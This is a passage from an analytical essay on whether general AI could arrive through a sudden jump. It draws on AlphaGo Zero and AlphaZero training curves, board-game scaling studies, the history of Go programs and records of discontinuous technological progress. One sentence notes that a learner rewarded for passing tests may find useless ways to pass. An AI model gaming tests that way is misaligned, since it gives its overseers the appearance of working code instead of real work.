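| Match against an earlier version | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

In a tournament with five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero, the program from the longer run, earned an Elo rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master had 4,858, AlphaGo Lee 3,739, and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, had 3,144. By the Elo formula, a player with AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master should win 87% of their games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a player who is 1,600 points behind can expect to win about one game in 10,000.

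The ratings are less reliable for comparing the programs with people. Silver and colleagues noted that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. They corrected for this by including the matches against the European champion and Lee Sedol, but the comparison with people still depends on only a handful of games.

Three hours into the shorter run, the program played mostly to capture stones, as beginners do. By hour 19 it had learned the basics of which groups of stones survive, and of influence and territory. It passed AlphaGo Lee's rating at hour 36. But it didn't learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, until much later in training. So a program partway through a run can be strong overall and still lack something that every human player of its strength knows.

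Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict people's moves. This imitator was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, even though it matched professionals' moves in only 49% of positions, against 54% for the imitator. That supports Byrnes's description of imitation as a quick start with a limit, at least in Go. But AlphaGo Master, which began by imitating people and then trained with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, still became far stronger than any person and ended up only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. Greenblatt expects developers to try this kind of mixture with any new paradigm.

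A better network design accounts for much of the gain over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of self-play games. Changing how the layers connect added over 600 Elo points, and combining AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about another 600. With either change alone, the program would win about 97% of games against a version without it. AlphaGo Zero therefore combined several improvements, including these two, which AlphaGo Master already had.

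AlphaGo Zero's three days of training took much more computing than the short time suggests. Each move of self-play took about 0.4 seconds, so if a game lasts 200 moves, one copy of the program would have needed about 12 years to play 4.9 million games. DeepMind fitted the games into three days by playing a great many at once. Even so, DeepMind encouraged the impression that the program needed little computing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that David Silver told a news agency that "algorithms matter much more" than data or computing power, and that AlphaGo Zero had only four processing units, where its predecessor had 48. The finished program used those four chips to play its matches, but training took far more.

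### From 2,400 to 4,000 points in 25 hours

In a footnote to his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt used the shorter run to estimate how quickly a program passes through the human range as compute increases. He read from the published curve that the program was rated about 2,400 at hour 15, roughly level with the 1,000th best human player, and about 4,000 by hour 40, somewhat above the best. The hour-15 version would have won about one game in 10,000 against the hour-40 version.

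Greenblatt then expressed the gain in standard deviations of human skill. In a field of 100,000 players whose skill follows a bell curve, the 1,000th best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the best is about 4.3 above it, a difference of about 2. With a million players, the difference is about 1.7. He put the gain at 1.9. The hardware was running throughout, so compute grew by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, which is 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives 4.4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, which he rounded to about 4.

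Greenblatt thinks this overstates the speed of progress through the human range in practice. He mentions the burst of improvement that smaller adjustments bring late in a run, but it probably didn't affect the period he measured. Silver and colleagues first shrank the adjustments after 400,000 of the 700,000 updates. If the updates came at an even pace, that was around hour 41, just after that period.

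Network size is a better reason for doubt. A network too big for a short run makes the early part of the curve too steep, and one too small for a long run makes the later part too flat. Greenblatt notes that the 40-block network seems to have needed more compute than the 20-block one to reach both 2,400 and 4,000, so size mattered. If a network of fewer than 20 blocks could have reached 2,400 well before hour 15, his figure of 4 is too high. But Silver and colleagues published self-play curves for only two sizes, so we don't know how large the error is.

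In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt therefore used a range of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. He defined a skilled player as 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one as 7.5 above it, which is 3 above the best person. Closing that gap of 5.5 standard deviations takes 1.4 to 2.75 tenfold increases (5.5/4 to 5.5/2), or 24 to 560 times the compute. Greenblatt gives a range of 30 to 300 times, for runs with the network and settings adapted to each amount of compute. If a laboratory could train a skilled player for $1 million, it would need $30 million to $300 million to train a strongly superhuman one by the same method.

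The training curves can be read as supporting both Byrnes and Greenblatt. As Byrnes says, the programs went from skilled to superhuman with more training and no new idea. But somebody would normally have enough compute to train the skilled program well before anybody could train the superhuman one, unless the method is new and its first users already have enough compute for the larger run.

For general AI, Greenblatt's estimate is lower, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute once AI matches the best people. He based it partly on the exam scores of GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, 1.2 higher on the LSAT for law schools, and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Greenblatt says his estimate has huge error bars. He also assumes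 that each tenfold increase makes the AI 1.25 times faster and allows three times as many copies to run, and the estimate doesn't include those benefits.

At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take about 4.6 tenfold increases, or nearly 40,000 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that is about four years of progress, compared with a little over a year at 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number taken from Go, although the four-year figure applies Greenblatt's number over a wider range than he meant it for.

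Search is one possible reason for the difference between Go and exams. Greenblatt thinks AlphaGo Zero might have gained only about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase if it had played without looking ahead. In DeepMind's tournament, the network from the 40-day run had a rating of 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without looking ahead, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Looking ahead for five seconds a move added over 2,100 points. This works because the program can calculate exactly which position follows each move.

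DeepMind also tested an intermediate version of the program every 1,000 updates, or about every six minutes, which makes some 240 tests between hours 15 and 40. Anyone who wanted to stop the run at a particular strength could have done so. Testing general AI that often would be much harder, because a match of quick games measures everything that matters about a Go program, while finding out whether an AI can run a long research project takes much longer than six minutes.

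### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board, and it updated one network continually instead of testing each new version against the best one so far. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compared AlphaZero with a leading program in each game.

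| Game | Whole run | When it passed an earlier program | Result of the finished program | Approximate rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish | 50 points |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91.2% against Elmo | 400 points |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours | Won 61% against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero | 80 points |

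The last column applies the Elo formula to the results and counts a draw as half a win. In chess, AlphaZero went from random moves to passing Stockfish, a program built on decades of engineering, in four hours, and finished the run about 50 Elo points ahead of it. The researchers note that frequent draws at the top level compress chess ratings, so the real difference in skill may be larger than 50 points suggests. Still, the result shows that a steep training curve can end in a modest lead over the previous best program. In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was not the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero.

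Training hours are also a poor measure of how hard a game is. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10^71 in shogi and 10^47 in chess. AlphaZero nevertheless passed the leading shogi program in half the time it needed to pass the leading chess program. The strongest shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, whereas chess programs had been superhuman for two decades. How soon a run overtakes an existing program therefore depends on how strong that program already is.

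The Go figures changed between two versions of the AlphaZero paper. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. In a message to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the whole Go run had grown from 34 hours and 21 million games to 13 days and 140 million games, and asked whether this was a typing error. The later figures, published in *Science*, make the Go training look much slower than the early publicity did.

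DeepMind used 5,000 of its AI chips to generate AlphaZero's games, so the 9 hours of chess training equal about five years on a single chip, and the 13 days of Go training equal almost 180 years. Repeated runs reached similar strength, which suggests that the result didn't depend on luck. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But only the learning algorithm was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

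### Strength and compute across many runs

Drawing a scaling curve takes many runs with networks of different sizes. DeepMind's programs took too much computation to train that many times, but programs for small games take far less. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He varied the size of the network, the length of the run and the size of the board, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The training took about 500 hours in total on a gaming graphics card.

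Performance in each run followed an S-shaped curve, from random play through a steep rise to a plateau. Jones took the best result at each level of compute, whichever run it came from. The line through these results also began flat, because no network played better than chance below a minimum amount of compute. It then rose steadily, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the programs played perfectly. A program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two-thirds of the games.

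Jones looked for spikes in strength, which might mean that a program had hit on some key insight once it had enough compute, and found none. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. He compared the pattern to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two-thirds of the numbers and so wins two-thirds of the time, without any insight. He cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

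Two other games gave the same answer. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They assigned each program a playing strength γ, related to its rating *r* by *r* = 400 log₁₀ γ. With a network of the best size for each amount of compute C, they found

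γ ∝ C^0.55

in both games. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 400 × 0.55 = 220 points, less than half as much as in Hex, and they couldn't explain the difference. The trend continued without a break until the programs came close to perfect play.

Neumann and Gros also worked out how large the network should be. The best size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large. By this rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Both programs improved very little towards the end of training, as networks that are too small do. Neumann and Gros warned that the rule might not carry over to Go, because Go has a much larger board and DeepMind used a different kind of network for it. If the rule does carry over, DeepMind could have trained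 considerably stronger programs with the same compute, and the plateaus in its curves are weak evidence about the limits of the method.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), programs for checkers and for Oware, an African board game, improved as their networks grew and then became worse. Neumann and Gros traced this to how often each position comes up. In most games a few positions are very common and a huge number are rare, with the *n*th most common appearing roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The programs learn the common positions best, and larger networks do better on rarer ones. This may explain the smooth curves, since progress consists of many small improvements on positions that each matter a little. In Oware and checkers, play converges on a small set of endings, so late positions that matter little for strategy are among the most common. The largest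 networks became better at those and worse at the important early ones. The Oware programs reached higher ratings with different training settings, so they hadn't stopped improving because they already played perfectly.

In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, strength rises smoothly with compute when each network has the right size, and the known exceptions are drops in strength. This is evidence against a jump that comes from training a slightly larger version of an existing system and crossing a hidden threshold. It is much weaker evidence against the jump that Byrnes predicts, because all these experiments kept the learning algorithm the same. A better algorithm would move the whole curve, and we can't tell from its smoothness how far. Greenblatt's threshold for a huge jump is an improvement equivalent to 400 times the compute. At the slope that Jones measured, an algorithm that much better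 would add about 1,300 Elo points at once, enough to win more than 99.9% of games against the old method.

The flat beginning of Jones's curve is also relevant to Byrnes's argument. Anyone who tried the method with too little compute would have seen random play and might have concluded that the method didn't work. But this explains why a method might be discovered late better than it explains a leap past existing systems, because a program that has just begun to improve on random play is still very weak.

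### What games provide

Silver and colleagues listed everything about Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero before training. This included the complete rules, such as which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, and the fact that the board is a grid that looks the same when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetry, but it still needed the rules. With the rules, a program can compute the exact consequence of any move without playing it, determine who has won, and play as many games as its computers can handle. A game of Go also has to end after 722 moves at most, so the program always gets a result soon.

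Most other work lacks at least one of these, though to differing degrees.

| | Exact consequences in advance | A definite result | Unlimited practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes, from a proof checker | Only with a supply of suitable problems |
| Programming | Mostly, by running the program | Partly, from tests | Only with a supply of suitable tasks |
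| Running a company | No | Late, and open to dispute | No |

Formal mathematics is more like a board game than any other work that matters outside games, because a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. The main difference is that mathematics has no opponent. In self-play, a program wins about half its games and can learn from nearly all of them. A program that tries to prove theorems learns little from problems it always solves and may learn nothing from problems it never solves, so a person or another program has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

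Tests are less reliable than a proof checker because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program can pass them all and still be wrong, and a learner rewarded for passing may find useless ways to pass. A Go program can't win in a useless way, because winning is the whole task.

For work in the physical world or among people, the time it takes to gather experience matters most. Neumann and Gros contrast AlphaZero, which generates its own data, with robots, which have to collect theirs through real interactions. If each attempt at some task took a day, 4.9 million attempts would take a single learner more than 13,000 years, and 10,000 copies working in parallel would still need about 16 months. An accurate enough simulation could shorten that, but nobody knows how to build one of a company or a hospital.

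AlphaGo Zero improved quickly because it could play games very fast, not because it learned a lot from each one. A person who plays five games a day for 30 years plays about 55,000, and AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times as many in three days. The learner Byrnes has in mind would have to learn much more from each experience, since he expects it to pick up a job such as running a company from about as much experience as a person gets. His evidence that an algorithm can do this is the human brain, and the training curves from Go don't add to that evidence.

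## Historical records: Go programs year by year, and jumps in other technologies

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days, but by then people had been writing Go programs for almost fifty years. Albert Zobrist wrote the first in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs played better than human beginners by 1987.

Go ranks count down from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. When two amateurs of different rank play, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, one for each rank between them. This handicap allowed even a weak program to play informative games against a strong person. Nick Wedd, who keeps a list of public matches between people and programs, converted the results to one scale in computer-go.info's *A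 graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. At the end of 1997, three young Taiwanese trainees, whom Wedd counts as 6 dan, each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 extra stones. One of the trainees won and two lost, so Handtalk was roughly 11 ranks weaker than them, or about 6 kyu.

| Date | Program | Evidence | Rough strength on the amateur scale |
|---|---|---|---|
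| End of 1997 | Handtalk | Won two of three games against 6-dan trainees with an 11-stone start | 6 kyu |
| 2011 | Zen | Its rating on KGS, an online Go server | 5 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Beat Yoda Norimoto, a 9-dan professional, with a 4-stone start | 5 to 6 dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 | At least 7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 | At least 9 dan |
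| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | Above 9 dan |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master | Higher still |

The ranks are approximate because Wedd treats a 9-dan professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan and ignores differences between national rating systems. The handicap games were also close. *Densei matches*, a list kept at the Dutch research institute CWI, shows that Crazy Stone beat Yoda by only 2.5 points. A year earlier, Crazy Stone and Zen had each played another 9-dan professional with the same handicap, and Zen had lost.

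Even a match against the top-ranked player doesn't settle who is stronger. Grace argues indirectly that Go programs became superhuman in 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89% of its games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie. If that earlier version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half of its games against him.

### How far AlphaGo stood above the trend

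For most of this history, programs gained about one stone a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a pace slightly below that in the Ing challenges, in which the best programs of the 1990s played young trainees for prize money. The handicap the programs needed fell unevenly, from 17 stones to 13 in one year and not at all over another three years.

Between about 2000 and 2006, faster computers barely improved Go programs. Then programmers adopted a form of tree search that plays out many games at random from a position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. It could use as many processors as people could supply. In a 2008 experiment with two such programs, each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with the gain shrinking as the programs got stronger. From 2009 to 2013, Zen's rating rose by close to one dan a year. So the change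 of method in 2006 restarted progress at about the old pace.

How early AlphaGo was depends on where the trend starts. Zen was at 5 dan in 2011, and a gain of one stone a year from there leads to 9 dan in 2015, so AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about a year late. Crazy Stone's win in March 2014 puts that program at about 5.5 dan, because Wedd counts a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones. At one stone a year from there, a program would have reached 9 dan in the autumn of 2017, so AlphaGo was about 18 months early. But the gain from Zen in 2011 to Crazy Stone in 2014 was only half a stone in nearly three years, and at that rate the remaining three and a half stones would have taken almost 20 years.

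These three readings largely explain why forecasts differed so much. According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among those who had expected to wait another decade. Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best people in four years, which was one year too soon. Brundage knew of no careful survey of experts, so the common story that everyone's forecast was off by a decade rests on a few quotations.

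Neural networks were also speeding up progress in Go programs before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, and a program by one or two researchers at Facebook had gained two or three ranks within months. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo came perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

The win over Fan Hui quickly raised expectations. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) includes the reaction of one researcher who now thought superhuman play was quite likely within reach. Lee Sedol still expected to beat AlphaGo. On the eve of their match, Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's figures for how AlphaGo's rating rose with the number of graphics chips to estimate its rating with the longer thinking time the match would allow. His estimate was about 3,500, roughly Lee's level, before counting any improvement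 to the program since October. Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance, and it won four games out of five.

### How much of it was hardware

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The other Go programs that Brundage could find used no more than about 36 processors, although Facebook's also had up to 64 graphics chips. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on several sizes of machine. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, it had a rating of around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, it was well over 3,000. So the extra hardware was worth more than 800 points, which is most of AlphaGo's lead. (These figures are for playing, not for training.)

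Even so, the older programs might not have done as well on the same machines. Going from 36 processors to 1,202 is about five doublings, which would have gained an older program about 500 points at 100 points per doubling, assuming no diminishing returns. Crazy Stone couldn't use graphics chips, which suited AlphaGo's networks well. Brundage also points out that even without looking ahead, AlphaGo played at least as well as earlier programs that did. The new algorithm therefore contributed a good deal, partly by making it worthwhile to use far more hardware than anyone had used before.

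Brundage also argued that if DeepMind had started its Go project 10 or 20 years later, with the hardware of that time, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in a single step. If the project had started 10 or 20 years earlier, the algorithm would probably have fallen short of superhuman play. The size of the jump thus depends on how much unused computing power has built up by the time somebody finds the method.

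Better playing hardware cannot explain the later gains, because AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that beat Lee and used a twelfth as many chips. DeepMind's programs gained about 2,000 rating points in the two years from the Fan Hui match to AlphaGo Zero, while the best chess programs gained about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. Go's record from 2015 to 2017 looks more like a sudden change to a much faster pace than a single jump, and one laboratory kept up that pace through several versions.

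### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to get from beginner to the best human level in several skills. For chess, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, to 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. In draughts, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the program Chinook was about level with the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994, when they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness.

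| Skill | Entered the human range | Reached the top | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | About 21 |
| Labelling photographs | After more than 14 years of work | Level of a trained person | 3 |

The StarCraft dates are from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and the start date rests on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The last row is from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the three years are the time AI took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Brundage noticed that AI was also roughly comparable to people at Atari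 video games for only a short time, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, its average score across the games was about six times the human level.

Board game programs took a long time to cross the human range, which is evidence that AI doesn't always cross it quickly. But much of the range in chess or Go lies between beginners and people who have studied for years. Go programs took about five years to get from the level of strong amateurs (Zen in 2011) to the top (AlphaGo in 2016), and five months to get from beating a 2-dan professional to beating Lee Sedol. The upper part of the range is more relevant to general AI, because language models are already well past the beginner's level at most mental work.

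### Neglected fields and crowded ones

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump to how little anybody had invested in Go before DeepMind. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* supports this. Individuals or pairs wrote Zen, Crazy Stone and most of the other leading programs, and university groups wrote the rest. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo and used Google's computers. When a field is neglected, a newcomer with money can make in a year or two all the improvements that a larger field would have made one at a time. General AI is now among the most crowded fields, where somebody has usually made the easy improvements already, so Christiano expects its jumps to be small.

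He also argues that a new technology is usually worse than the old one at first. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it overtakes the old one. In a large field, people start to invest while it is still behind, as they did with solar power and digital computers, so anyone who plots the performance of both can see the gap narrow well before the new one takes the lead. He allows for one exception, a private project that works in secret for some time, but he thinks such projects matter less as a field grows.

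Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. In 1903 many people were working on flight with balloons and airships, but few were working on aeroplanes. Similarly, a small group could build general AI with an unfamiliar method that few others had worked on, even though AI as a whole was crowded. The ingredient missing for general AI could be as neglected as computer Go was. Companies compete to build systems they can sell soon, so they would put little money into a method that produces nothing saleable until it is nearly complete, like the one Byrnes has in mind. Crowding may also be more an effect of gradual progress than a cause of it. Many people enter a field when it offers plenty of small, profitable improvements, so crowding is much better evidence of what recent progress was like than of whether a big, hard discovery remains.

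Christiano answers that one could say the same of better rockets, solar panels or semiconductors. Each technology might have had an overlooked method that would overtake all the others. If overlooked methods often did that, the history of technology should contain many large jumps.

### A hundred years of progress at once

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. For each technology, they chose something measurable, such as the height of the tallest building, collected the records, and fitted a line or an exponential curve to past progress. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented, and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record.

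Nuclear weapons produced the largest clear jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more, or around 5,600 years at the same pace. AI Impacts used its full data to put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. If progress were instead a straight line, with a gain of 1.5 every thousand years, the jump would be three million years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, which the researchers had to make by judgement.

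AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them of at least a century's. Many of the jumps were in records so sparse or erratic that a large departure meant little. Ten events produced a jump of at least a century's progress that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the possible causes of each.

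| Event | Record it broke | Years of earlier progress | What may have caused the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | The start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition; the ship lost money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Replaced ships, which took over a week |
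| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Gave up accuracy and payload for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Aeroplanes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
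| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to get that far |
| A copper-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new family of materials |

The flight of 1919 is the closest parallel to what Byrnes predicts. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 and were already faster than ships, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because no aeroplane could fly 1,600 miles without landing. When one finally could, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected some 16 years of improvement in speed all at once. A new learning algorithm might similarly improve for years on small problems and affect the record for general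 ability only when it could do a whole job. But Grace observes that in a similar case, the intercontinental missile, anyone who had compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Byrnes's scenario also requires the early improvement to go largely unnoticed, in a field where a great many people are watching for it.

Several of the other jumps happened because hardly anybody had been trying. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years because there wasn't enough cargo to fill it. The Germans could perhaps have built something like the Paris Gun earlier, but a gun that could only aim at something as large as a city had little military use. Christiano can count both as support. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him. Armies had cared about explosives for centuries, yet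 one project made as much progress as thousands of years at the earlier rate. Physicists had discovered fission only shortly before, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth spending the equivalent of $23 billion on it. The size of the jump also depends on the measure, because the first nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

Many famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin didn't put the decline in syphilis deaths as much as ten years ahead of its earlier trend, since doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, treatment. After the printing press, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, which is more a change in rate than a jump. Such changes in rate often accompany jumps. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided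 with a jump. Grace made this comparison quickly and would want it checked, but progress in Go after 2015 fits the pattern.

### What the count says about AI

The researchers picked trends that they or others suspected of containing jumps, so the share with a clear jump of a century or more, 12 out of 38, is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Some of the data are poor, and Grace expects that a recount could change one or two of the ten events. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. The second group is the better comparison for general ability, because developers aim at it directly and customers pay for it.

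The counts give two possible base rates. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of a century or more, and about 14% of its total improvement came in such jumps. If AI improves a lot in the next ten years, the yearly figure is misleadingly low, because it comes mostly from long periods in which little happened. The 14% is then a better guide, though the way the researchers chose their trends inflates it.

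Neither figure directly answers the question about general AI, because the study counted only jumps of ten years or more, and Greenblatt's threshold for a huge jump is two years. Only two of the 38 trends are about AI. The study lists both as having no ten-year jump, but both contain a smaller one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a four-year jump in 2008 in an otherwise very regular record. A new version of Rybka took the lead then, but the rating list also moved to faster computers, which added about 120 points to the average program's rating. Other lists that kept their old hardware also show a large jump, so Rybka accounts for a good part of it.

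The second case is AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning (training networks with many layers). AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in the annual ImageNet competition mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team still mislabelled at least 25%. Grace judges AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend, and that trend covers just two years. So AI does sometimes jump a few years ahead in one skill. A jump of the same size across nearly all mental work would be much rarer if the skills improve separately, as Hanson would expect, but not much rarer if they all depend on one algorithm.

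AI Impacts has considered the argument that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, so that finding it would bring most of the gain at once. The group replies that people have invented many simple and valuable things, but large jumps are rare. It would change its view if it saw good evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that such inventions tend to cause jumps. The group thought AlphaZero might have been a jump in the ability to play several games with one method, but asked whether anyone had been trying to improve on that measure before.

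Byrnes concedes that such sudden arrivals are rare, and of his exceptions only the nuclear chain reaction overlaps with the ten events. The others, such as the wheeled suitcase, may well have been overdue, but to support a sudden general AI, an example must also have been far ahead of what came before. Nuclear weapons are his only example that clearly moved a long record by a large amount.

### When the next paradigm might arrive

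These records show the size of past advances but give little indication of when the next one is due. Scott Alexander estimated this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), addressing readers who think general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and both the transformer and language models to 2017. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. By this rule, counting from 2026, the next advance as large as language models should come in about nine years, and the next as large as deep learning in about 16.

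The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two advances. If *T* years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next is more than *t* years away is

T / (T + t).

The chance of no such advance within *t* years is one half when *t* equals *T*, which is 9 years for an advance like language models and 16 for one like deep learning. There is a one in four chance that the advance comes within a third of *T*, which is three years for the first and a little over five for the second. Alexander stresses these earlier dates because people who think language models will suffice expect general AI about that soon. The formula also gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years for the first and more than 48 for the second.

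The estimate uses only the time since the last advance, so it depends heavily on which advance is chosen. Alexander's list of landmarks has later entries in 2022, for chatbots trained on human feedback, and in 2024, for models that reason at length before answering. If he had counted the 2024 entry as a paradigm, the median wait would be two years. The list also has nothing between 1967 and 2010, the date he gives for modern deep learning, so in 2009 the rule would have predicted a wait of another 42 years. One such miss doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it shows how little the rule reflects the state of research.

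Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will soon add to it. He argues that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly makes up for easy ideas running out. The early end of Byrnes's guess, 5 to 25 years from 2025, is somewhat later than Alexander's. Both estimates are also uncertain because the next paradigm could be as large as language models and still not lead to general AI, in which case the wait would include a second gap between paradigms.

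An early arrival need not be a jump. Alexander expects laboratories to stay with language models as long as more compute keeps improving them. If that stops, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate. On this account, the change of paradigm would barely show in the historical record.

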